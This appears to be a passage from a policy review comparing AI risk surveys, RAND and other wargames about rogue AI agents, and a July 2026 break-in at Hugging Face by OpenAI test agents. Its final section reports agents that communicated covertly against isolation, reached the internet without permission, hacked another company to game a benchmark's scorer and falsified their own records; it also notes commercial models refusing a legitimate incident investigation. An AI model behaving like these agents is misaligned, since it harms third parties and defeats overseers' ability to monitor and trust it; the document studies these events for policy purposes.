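The levels of the scale are also uneven. Saeri and colleagues put permanent authoritarian rule on the same level as 1 million deaths, though they concede that 100 million might be a closer equivalent. After a pilot, they raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left a gap below the new threshold, so a loss of $50 billion has no level.

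The panel members were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Some members nominated themselves, and about 79% of the members who gave a region came from North America or Europe. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths, so the comparison cannot show that this panel was too pessimistic.

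Any exaggeration by the panel was probably uneven, because the experts rated severity only in their own fields, where they may be unusually worried. Exaggerating every risk equally would not change the order, but a particularly anxious group of specialists could move its own subject up the ranking. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, had no influence on the analysis or the findings.

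### Who suffers and who should act

The experts also judged who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. They rated AI users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and the companies that supply computing power and data as only minimally vulnerable to most of them. They gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

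Saeri and colleagues note that this division is normal in other dangerous industries. Airline passengers bear most of the danger, while manufacturers and regulators have the duty to prevent accidents. But mandatory standards and liability give aircraft manufacturers a strong reason to be careful, and the equivalents for AI are weak or missing. The panel thought AI developers also faced risks, mainly lawsuits, damage to their reputation and new regulation. A developer that chose its main concern out of self-interest would presumably watch those risks more closely than harm to other people.

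Better evidence could in principle settle who is vulnerable, but not who is responsible, because responsibility is partly a moral and legal question. Two governments with the same data might still disagree about whether to act against a developer or the criminals who use its product.

### What American practitioners feared

The Delphi panel came mostly from universities and other research organisations, and only 12 members reported working for a government. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people closer to the decisions. Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, and the Forecasting Research Institute collected 111 responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. About 87% of the respondents had worked for the US government or still did, for a median of ten years.

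Each respondent ranked the top three threats from AI to American national security. Of the respondents, 72% included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. Security flaws in AI systems and the gradual surrender of human agency to AI tied at 39%. Concentration of power was not among these leading threats, though it ranked near the top in the Delphi study. The question's wording may explain part of the difference, since dominance by an American company or the American government is not an obvious threat to American national security.

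The term "adversarial misuse" doesn't specify who the adversary is, and the 25 respondents who answered questions about chemical and biological weapons disagreed about this. Some worried mainly about small groups, and others about state programmes large enough to turn a pathogen into a weapon. Respondents ranked the risks differently again when asked about the military's own use of AI. Their top fear was that AI would speed up decisions until human commanders could no longer keep control, and their third was that an adversary's AI would erode American technological superiority.

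The respondents also estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents said 10% or more. Someone who gives loss of control a one-in-three chance can still rank misuse first if they expect most such episodes to be minor or reversible, and other answers suggest that many respondents did expect this. Only 26% thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%.

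Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% set the limit below 1%, 26% set it at 5% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name a figure. Among those who gave definite answers on both the risk and the limit, 61% placed the risk at or above their own limit.

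This is the survey's most striking result, but it comes from a small group. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave both answers, so the 61% amounts to about 34 people, less than a third of the sample. Some of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, such as 1% to 5%, so their exact estimate of the risk might have been slightly below their limit. Of the 56, 45% clearly put the risk above their limit. Many of these practitioners seem to think their country is running a risk they would not accept, but nobody knows whether they are a majority.

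According to the survey's foreword, practitioners cannot agree whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered, but the underlying question was whether reliable warning signs would come before an AI system with human-level ability in every field. On that question, 39% of respondents were confident, another 5% were very confident, and 39% were sceptical. Signs that a very capable system was about to arrive would not necessarily show that its operators were losing control of it. Still, the split matters for any government that plans to wait for more evidence. In written comments, respondents complained that no process exists for turning a warning into a decision. None of the cybersecurity specialists were highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits on a network, and nearly half said this would depend entirely on how the system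 was built.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on AI risk, funded the survey and was IST's partner in the wider project. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, but FLI had a clear view on the subject. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

The sample is probably a bigger problem than the funding. IST invited 350 people through its professional networks and their suggestions, so the survey may overrepresent people who already think AI risk is important. All the respondents were American, and more than half named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise. The options appeared in the same order for everyone, which can favour those near the top. Even so, respondents were divided on how to weigh the speed of AI development against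 safety, with 38% wanting a balance, 32% leaning towards safety and 29% towards speed. They answered before OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had been involved in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, and some might have answered differently a month later.

### Australian ratings and the meaning of a number

The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute think tank, reports how 64 experts rated five AI threats to Australia. Using the method of the British government's national risk assessment, they estimated the chance that each threat would cause at least moderate harm within five years. The threshold for moderate harm was more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in economic costs.

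The experts ranked first the threat of AI making dangerous capabilities easier to obtain, such as building biological weapons or launching advanced cyberattacks. They thought this was 40% to 50% likely to cause harm, and expected 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage a year if it did. They thought an AI laboratory was 10% to 20% likely to lose control of its AI. The article gives no likelihoods for the other three threats: users' reliance on incompetent AI agents, agents that exceed their authority, and the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

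"Dangerous capabilities" tops both the Australian and Delphi lists, but the term means something different in each. In the Australian list it referred to what AI enables people to do, a form of misuse, and the experts rated loss of control separately. A security agency would find those categories easier to use, since the police can investigate people who misuse a model and a regulator can set rules for a laboratory.

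The surveys also differ in what they mean by loss of control, as their estimates show.

| Source | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals, under business as usual | 5 years | about 17% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI operates outside human control, at any level of harm | 10 years | 33% (median) |
| The Strategist | A laboratory loses control, causing more than nine deaths or $20 million in costs | 5 years | 10–20% |

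If the yearly risk were constant, 33% over ten years would be about 18% over five. The three estimates would then be remarkably close, even though one is for any loss of control, one for an event that might kill ten people and one for a worldwide catastrophe. Small incidents should be much more likely than large ones. Differences in definition and geography may explain some of the similarity. The experts may also have been expressing a general level of worry and would have given similar numbers for a wide range of events. A government that used any of these figures to calculate expected loss could get very different results depending on which event it thought the figure described.

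The Strategist compares loss of control to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence, and ranks all five AI threats above terrorist attacks on public transport. These comparisons set opinions about events with little or no precedent beside ratings of dangers that have occurred many times. Between 78% and 93% of the experts, depending on the threat, considered the government's current measures inadequate. The ratings come from the AI Legislation Stress Test, a project of Good Ancestors, which described itself in a submission to a New South Wales inquiry as a charity dedicated to reducing existential risk (Good Ancestors Policy, 2023).

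The surveys are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Tkeshelashvili, who led the IST survey, and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors are among the Delphi study's many contributing authors, so some of the same people may have shaped more than one result.

### From a ranking to a budget

A coalition deciding where to spend its money needs to know how far each danger can be reduced as well as how severe it is, because money may do little about the worst one. In the Delphi study, experts estimated that mitigation would cut the chance of catastrophe by about ten percentage points for both dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, nine for weapons and cyberattacks, and eight for misaligned AI. A coalition that wanted the largest reduction would therefore put competitive dynamics in joint first place, whereas one that looked only at the risk remaining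 after mitigation would leave them off its list. But the experts imagined different sets of measures, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask what those measures would cost or whether they would work. They suggest that a grave risk that nobody knows how to reduce might call for a different response, such as restricting the use of AI systems or placing a moratorium on developing the most advanced ones.

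Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked which measures would be effective against catastrophic AI risks in general. Respondents had the most faith in testing and evaluating models, which 74% rated four or five out of five, and the least in international coordination. Yet their greatest diplomatic worry was the lack of international norms for military AI, and 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. They may have thought an agreement worth attempting even if it was likely to fail. A government that read only the effectiveness ratings or only the diplomatic answers would either fund testing at home or send negotiators abroad, depending on which it read.

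The survey respondents considered dangers that someone else had already labelled, but officials in a crisis exercise may have to work out what kind of danger they face before they can rank it.

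## RAND's exercises with an unidentified attacker

RAND, an American research organisation, runs crisis exercises called "Day After AGI", in which players advise the US president after a breakthrough or disaster involving AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, commonly means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers disagree about the definition. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the players face a deadly cyberattack and don't know who is behind it. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four runs of this exercise, held over two months from spring 2025.

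The method is older than the interest in AGI. RAND had used it to study nuclear proliferation, and its *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six runs in 1995 about information warfare in an imagined conflict between Iran and the United States.

### Two meetings a week apart

Each run lasts two hours and needs no preparation. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the most senior American security officials below the president. Each player represents the interests of an office but need not imitate anyone who has held it. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion. The scenario is set in the near future, with politics and technology much as they were in 2025.

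The four groups had 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted of 11 officials, while another had one government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

At the first meeting, the players learn that a cyberattack has struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles. An intelligence assessment reports similar attacks in other countries, which could mean that no single country was the target or that the attacker wanted to hide among the victims. The government cannot tell who is responsible. Its options include taking military action against suspected states and shutting down digital systems.

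In all four runs, the players tried to shut down systems that might be infected and to cut critical infrastructure off from further attack. They doubted the government could do either. Private companies own and operate most of the equipment, some of it comes from foreign manufacturers, and no one knew which systems were most exposed. The players relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, but they wanted much more detail about what to disconnect first. They also worried about the economic and social damage their own emergency measures would do.

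The second meeting is set a week later, when the players receive confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to act on their own, for example by taking over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they do not communicate. All four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area and would presumably destroy equipment the defenders needed too. Many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible by this stage.

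The players also worried that China or another state would exploit the emergency, and asked for ways to deter that. So they still saw rival states as a threat after learning that AI agents were responsible, although what they wanted from those states had changed.

### How the suspected attacker changed the response

The players' recommendations depended above all on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's role |
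|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move forcefully to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member of the coalition |
| AI agents outside anyone's control | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents from spreading | Partner whose rapid help is needed |

The first response conflicts with the other two. Smith and colleagues point out that the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to cooperate closely against an AI system. Identifying the attacker was therefore very valuable for choosing a response.

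The conflict arises because each kind of attacker is vulnerable to different things. Deterrence might work on China, because its leaders can weigh a threat and the United States could put its armed forces and trade at risk. Terrorists may have little that a government can threaten, but investigators can look for their members, money and equipment, and will need help from the countries where these are. Neither method suits AI agents that no one directs. A threat works only on something that understands it and has something to lose, and the players did not know whether the agents met either condition. They wanted analysts to study what such an agent might be trying to achieve, partly so that someone could communicate with it. Until then, the defenders would have to rely on technical measures such as disconnecting machines, and the agents could survive in any country that left its networks open.

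The players also wanted to know who had made or owned the AI agents, and whether the attack was deliberate. If a Chinese laboratory had lost control of them, threatening China's government might only discourage it from sharing technical details that could help stop them. A government therefore needs to learn what carried out the attack, who built it and whether anyone gave the order, and it may learn these things at different times.

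It might have to act before it has all of them. Harding and Dickson, two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran wargames about deadly cyberattacks on the United States. They report in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* that players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind the attack. In RAND's exercise, by contrast, players said that uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures, even disruptive ones. Together, the findings suggest that officials could feel strong pressure to act while having no agreed target.

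In 1940 Admiral Stark asked which mistakes the country could reverse, and the same question applies here. If the United States wrongly blamed China and mobilised, it might start a war and lose the partner it needed to contain the agents. If it wrongly cleared China and shared details of its damaged networks, it might help the attacker. A limited request for information would be easier to reverse than a mobilisation, although the United States would lose time if China was responsible.

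Attribution can also be a political choice. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, the Syrian government did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. The players in RAND's exercise mostly treated attribution as finding out who was responsible, but a real committee would also have to decide whether to name the attacker publicly, since an accusation could create pressure to retaliate.

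### Measures that suit any attacker

Players also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening cyber defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The Federation of American Scientists' scheme would similarly favour spending to reduce vulnerability and limit consequences when the threat is uncertain.

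"No regret" measures can still have drawbacks. Isolating a data centre cuts off everyone who uses it, possibly including hospitals and the investigators. A remote shutdown switch in every robot or vehicle would be useful against a terrorist or a rogue AI agent, but it could become a target if an attacker found a way to operate it. For this reason, some players thought the switches would have to be physical. Two groups also discussed whether such switches would threaten security and civil rights. A government that could turn off any connected machine would have considerable power over its citizens, so a measure against loss of control could make concentration of power more likely.

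Other proposals depended on preparation. All four groups wanted backups for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care. Players in one group warned that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need a separate secure system to coordinate its response. At least some players in every group wanted to keep developing AI during the crisis because they expected to need it for cyber defence. But more capable AI could also create new risks, so a committee that followed this advice would still have to decide which AI development to permit.

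All four groups also wanted to set up a back channel to China about rogue AI agents before any crisis. The channel would be most useful if the attacker was an AI system or a terrorist group, but it might also help the two governments avoid a wider war if one of them was to blame. It would not commit the United States to a theory of who had attacked, as a mobilisation or a large transfer of technical information would. It might therefore count as another no-regret measure, although Smith and colleagues do not list it as one.

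Two groups of players discussed at length what to ask of the public, but neither reached a consensus. Some players thought civilians might have to help, as in a civil defence emergency, even by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

### How much the script decided

RAND's design partly explains why attribution seemed so important. The organisers withheld the attacker's identity, then asked the players how to respond without knowing it. The first turn also raised the possibility of AI agents, so the players did not have to think of it themselves. An official finding then identified the attacker within a week. In a real investigation, agencies might disagree for months or confidently accuse the wrong party. The second turn followed a prepared script, so the players faced no consequences for any mistake in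 the first, such as threatening the wrong country.

Smith and colleagues say they emphasised loss of control because its potential scale is so large, even though nobody knows how it would happen. RAND's supporters include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both major funders of work on catastrophic AI risk, but RAND says donors do not influence its findings. The exercise does not show how likely such an attack is.

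The exercises also do not show which threat American officials would suspect first. Smith and colleagues report that players in every run discussed the likely culprit, but do not say how many chose China, terrorists or AI. Two-thirds of the players were analysts, and readers cannot tell whether their suspicions differed from those of the officials. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs, and RAND analysts used notes to decide which judgements had mattered most.

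The finding that the responses are incompatible is more robust, since it doesn't depend on a vote or the number of participants. A country cannot easily treat China as an enemy and an indispensable partner in the same week. Four runs cannot establish how often real officials would choose badly, or whether better attribution would improve their choices. Smith and colleagues suggested testing the second point by giving future players a way to analyse and attribute the attack quickly.

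All the players also represented the United States. They could decide to ask China for help, but no one played a Chinese official who might refuse or demand a concession in return. The exercise shows that the players wanted cooperation, but it doesn't show whether they could have obtained it.

### Exercises with a clearer threat

Other scenarios in the RAND series give the players a more definite danger. Cyber Surprise begins with China ahead in using AI for cyber operations. In Two Moonshots, the players learn that China has launched a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for government support because it believes its own system has achieved AGI. The players have to judge whether either claim about AGI is credible, but they have no attacker to identify.

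Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found after six runs that the players' main concern determined their policy. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or counter China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some American advantage for an understanding with China. In Robot Insurgency, China became a partner after the players received new facts, whereas in Two Moonshots, players with the same facts could still disagree about whether to treat it as one. Better attribution would not have settled that disagreement, since everyone already knew who was running the Chinese programme.

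The players disagreed partly about whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. If it did, even a short delay might be disastrous, and players who believed this favoured aggressive action that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who doubted it had less reason to risk a crisis with China. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether such an advantage existed.

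In Viral Uplift, a scenario about biological misuse, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create. It causes a pandemic, and states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 players. The players debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. They also disagreed about whether AI merely makes biological weapons easier to develop or fundamentally changes the threat. The first view might support familiar work against dangerous groups and states, while the second gives a stronger reason to control the models.

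The players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. As in Robot Insurgency, they valued a capability that would help against several culprits, since an early warning system can detect an outbreak whether a state, a terrorist or a careless researcher caused it. The government could not use such a system to determine whom to punish, but the players also wanted better intelligence.

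When the attacker is known, the main question can become where to put the defences. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which an American team faced attacks on ten parts of the transport system, including ports, railways and the AI tools that help to run them. The team knew the attacker was China but couldn't protect everything. It divided its defences between older infrastructure and the newer AI systems. China concentrated its first attacks on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days.

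RAND tried a similar approach in Europe, which provides a partial check on the American results. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet ministers during a wave of AI-enabled crime. Criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the players' government had publicly backed and funded. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so the government lost the influence it had gained by funding FlowGPT.

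The threat was misuse from the beginning, but the ministers still struggled to decide whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and wanted thresholds agreed in advance. They could not independently assess the model's risks and had to rely on what its developer told them. Restricting FlowGPT would have damaged a national asset and exposed the government's own mistake. These problems would have remained even if the police had identified every criminal. The European players also had to choose whether to share intelligence only with a small circle of trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. A small circle protects secrets, but criminals can also attack countries outside it, and those countries may hold useful evidence.

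The European and American players faced different crises, so these differences cannot be attributed to nationality, but they suggest that the partners players want depend on the threat. American players in Two Moonshots disagreed over whether to compete with China or seek an understanding with it, whereas all four Robot Insurgency groups wanted its help against rogue AI. The Europeans had to decide how far to extend cooperation against criminals beyond their allies. Smith and colleagues write far more about China than about America's allies, whom they mention mainly as part of the broader international response, so they give little indication of what an ally would do if it doubted Washington's account of the attack.

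### Cooperation in Intelligence Rising

A longer-running game, Intelligence Rising, does let a player refuse an American offer. Players represent the governments of the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the recollections of three senior facilitators, who oversaw 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

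The facilitators found that companies usually sided with their home governments, which created an American and a Chinese bloc. The bloc that was losing the race often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Players frequently used espionage to steal secret algorithms or model weights, the numbers that encode what an AI system has learned. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, so the race did not necessarily have a single winner.

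Cooperation was difficult and usually required governments to intervene. The Chinese players could nationalise companies more easily, while the American players could more easily form partnerships with them. Even when the players agreed to slow down and work on safety, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Yet good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors. The facilitators came to believe that an agreement would often have to guarantee the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. They also became more willing to accept that China might win the race if such an agreement protected Western countries.

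This experience makes the plan for rapid Chinese help in Robot Insurgency look fragile. A government would have to ask China for help during an emergency, perhaps soon after suspecting it of causing the attack. If players find it hard to build trust during a game about AI strategy, an improvised request seems even less likely to succeed. This strengthens the case for setting up a back channel beforehand.

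Intelligence Rising starts from conditions that resemble a race, so the frequency of races in the game is not independent evidence that they will occur. One of its stated purposes is to make players aware of catastrophic risks. The three facilitators are also reporting on a game they ran, and they may remember crises better than quiet games. An outsider conducted structured interviews with them, which helps, but could not recover details they had forgotten. Their account is more useful for understanding how agreements break down, through theft and secret development, than for estimating how often this would happen outside the game.

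### Wargames as experiments

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) object more generally to how analysts draw conclusions from wargames. They argue that most games that claim to test a hypothesis have too few runs and too many uncontrolled variables. Players bring different backgrounds, and a game biases them strongly towards action. In a two-hour exercise, waiting for more intelligence may feel like a failure to play, although a real committee might sensibly wait.

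The outcome of League and Dawson's own small test changed with the instructions. They had AI models play two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models avoided war, even after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When they told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear strikes. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot identify the cause. Human players may well behave differently, but the result is a reason to look closely at the role RAND gives its players. A committee advising the president on an American response could judge a cyberattack differently from a group whose task is to protect people everywhere.

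Larger games can address some of these objections. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used games with 580 players to study how cyber weapons affect nuclear stability and whether technological uncertainty leads to escalation or restraint. They found that fear about cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. The RAND players who expected uncertainty to make them more aggressive could still be right, since they had many responses short of nuclear war, but the finding shows why researchers should test such expectations. Another team argues in War on the Rocks that games can serve as laboratories and produce large sets of data on human decisions. In its game Tantalus, players choose an action and then learn what threats the others have made to deter it, which lets the researchers study deterrence more directly.

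Researchers could run a similar test of attribution by giving many groups the same cyberattack and randomly telling each group that China, terrorists or AI agents were responsible, or that no one knew who was. Comparing the groups' choices would separate the effect of attribution from the effect of the attack. Ten groups of 12 for each of the four versions would require 480 players, nearly ten times as many as Robot Insurgency had. Senior officials have little time for these exercises, so researchers would probably have to rely on less experienced people or accept a smaller sample.

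Girven, a RAND researcher on the project, describes its aim as "not prediction but preparedness" and reports 52 runs across nine scenarios. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now counts hundreds of simulations. Preparedness is a more modest standard than prediction, and an exercise meets it by exposing a missing plan or an impossible combination of policies. Robot Insurgency did both. More runs could reveal further gaps, but they would not correct a mistaken assumption that every run shared. Real events provide a different check. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and investigators had an actual attack to explain.

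## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that developers share and download. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents were OpenAI's, but for about a week neither company knew that. After they found out, politicians, regulators and OpenAI still disagreed about whether the danger lay in the AI, in OpenAI as a company or in the way it had tested its models.

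### A week without a culprit

Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole operation, and that the company had informed law enforcement. The company did not know which model powered the agents, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions.

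Hugging Face accused no state or gang, but both of its suggestions implied that an outsider had misused an AI model to attack it. In fact, the main model was an unreleased one run by its own developer, and nobody had told it to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face correctly identified the kind of tool within days, but it did not suggest an accident at another American AI company as a possible explanation.

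OpenAI first responded as a possible victim. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). (A timeline based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference dates this contact to 16 July.) On 19 July a monitoring system flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network, where agents were still at work. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials that its staff had found while investigating. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised from that reply that it was looking at the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

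| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool had raised an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue | Nothing |
| 16 July | Unidentified AI agents had attacked Hugging Face | AI agents had attacked it, but not whose |
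| 19 July | Something was wrong in its own network | No change |
| 20–21 July | Its own agents had attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were responsible |

OpenAI therefore had part of the answer seven weeks before it had reason to look for it. In early July its security staff fixed an outage that the agents had caused, and the repairs happened to erase the agents' messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the leaders of that response did not know about the messages or understand their significance. OpenAI restarted the evaluations, and within days the agents had found another way to communicate.

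In RAND's scenario, officials also learn after a week that AI agents were responsible, but the government makes the finding, whereas in July 2026 OpenAI made it by comparing information with Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after the FBI had received notice of the attack.

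### What the investigations established

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that models were so fixed on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym that they broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions. It identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later, it said the pre-release model was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

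Two longer accounts followed on 26 August. One was OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came from researchers at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research prototype, so GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part.

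They also revised the account of the agents' motive. The agents had found a way to produce the test's answers days before the attack. Their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI found that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

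The investigation was unusually open, but OpenAI set limits on it. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. They concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July, and the agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they report that it removed little that was important to their conclusions.

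The evidence also had weaknesses. Agents had deliberately falsified entries in at least 7% of the roughly 1,300 agent records. The falsifications the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to detect. The researchers also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

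### Who was the dangerous actor?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and put much of the blame on misalignment, meaning that the models did not behave as their developers wanted. No human directed the attack, and many agents recorded that it was outside their task before joining it. At the height of the attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and over 90% of them took part. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from taking private data. OpenAI also found that it had rewarded similar cheating during training, which may have made the prototype more likely to cheat in the test.

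Another explanation is the design of the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it, some with enough computing budget to run for days. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Wijk and colleagues agree that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. They examined the test's role because OpenAI had asked them to add that question.

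OpenAI had also tested the prototype without protections that it gives its customers. It later found that running the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could cut attempts to compromise computer systems more than a hundredfold. It calculates that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted staff over a day before the break-in. OpenAI produced these figures itself, after the break-in, when it knew what to look for. If they are roughly right, the prototype was dangerous mostly under conditions that OpenAI could have avoided.

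Most of the politicians who took up the case blamed OpenAI. In July, Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked why the company had not detected the activity as it happened. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry and called OpenAI's decision not to take more drastic action "reckless". He sent the company 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He also complained that OpenAI had given the outside investigators too limited a view, and asked who is liable "when AI goes rogue", as CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reports. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published what it learned.

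The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, in The Indian Express, cites a person familiar with the inquiry who said that the agency had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July. But the same person expected the inquiry to cover harm from rogue AI systems. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. His argument fits deliberate misuse better than the July attack, since OpenAI had told its agents to solve a test and they broke into another company.

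Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the White House's new AI task force, avoided this difficulty by treating AI as a product. In October, he said of AI that hacks government or private websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, 2026). On this view, the developer is responsible whether or not it ordered the hack. The rule is easy to apply once someone has identified the model, and it gives developers a reason to test more safely. But it doesn't help a government estimate how likely the next incident is, or whether better-run tests would prevent it.

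The break-in also entered the debate about the threat from rival states. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) cited this as evidence that unreliable access to American models could drive customers to Chinese ones. Hugging Face had written that its experience was not an argument against safeguards.

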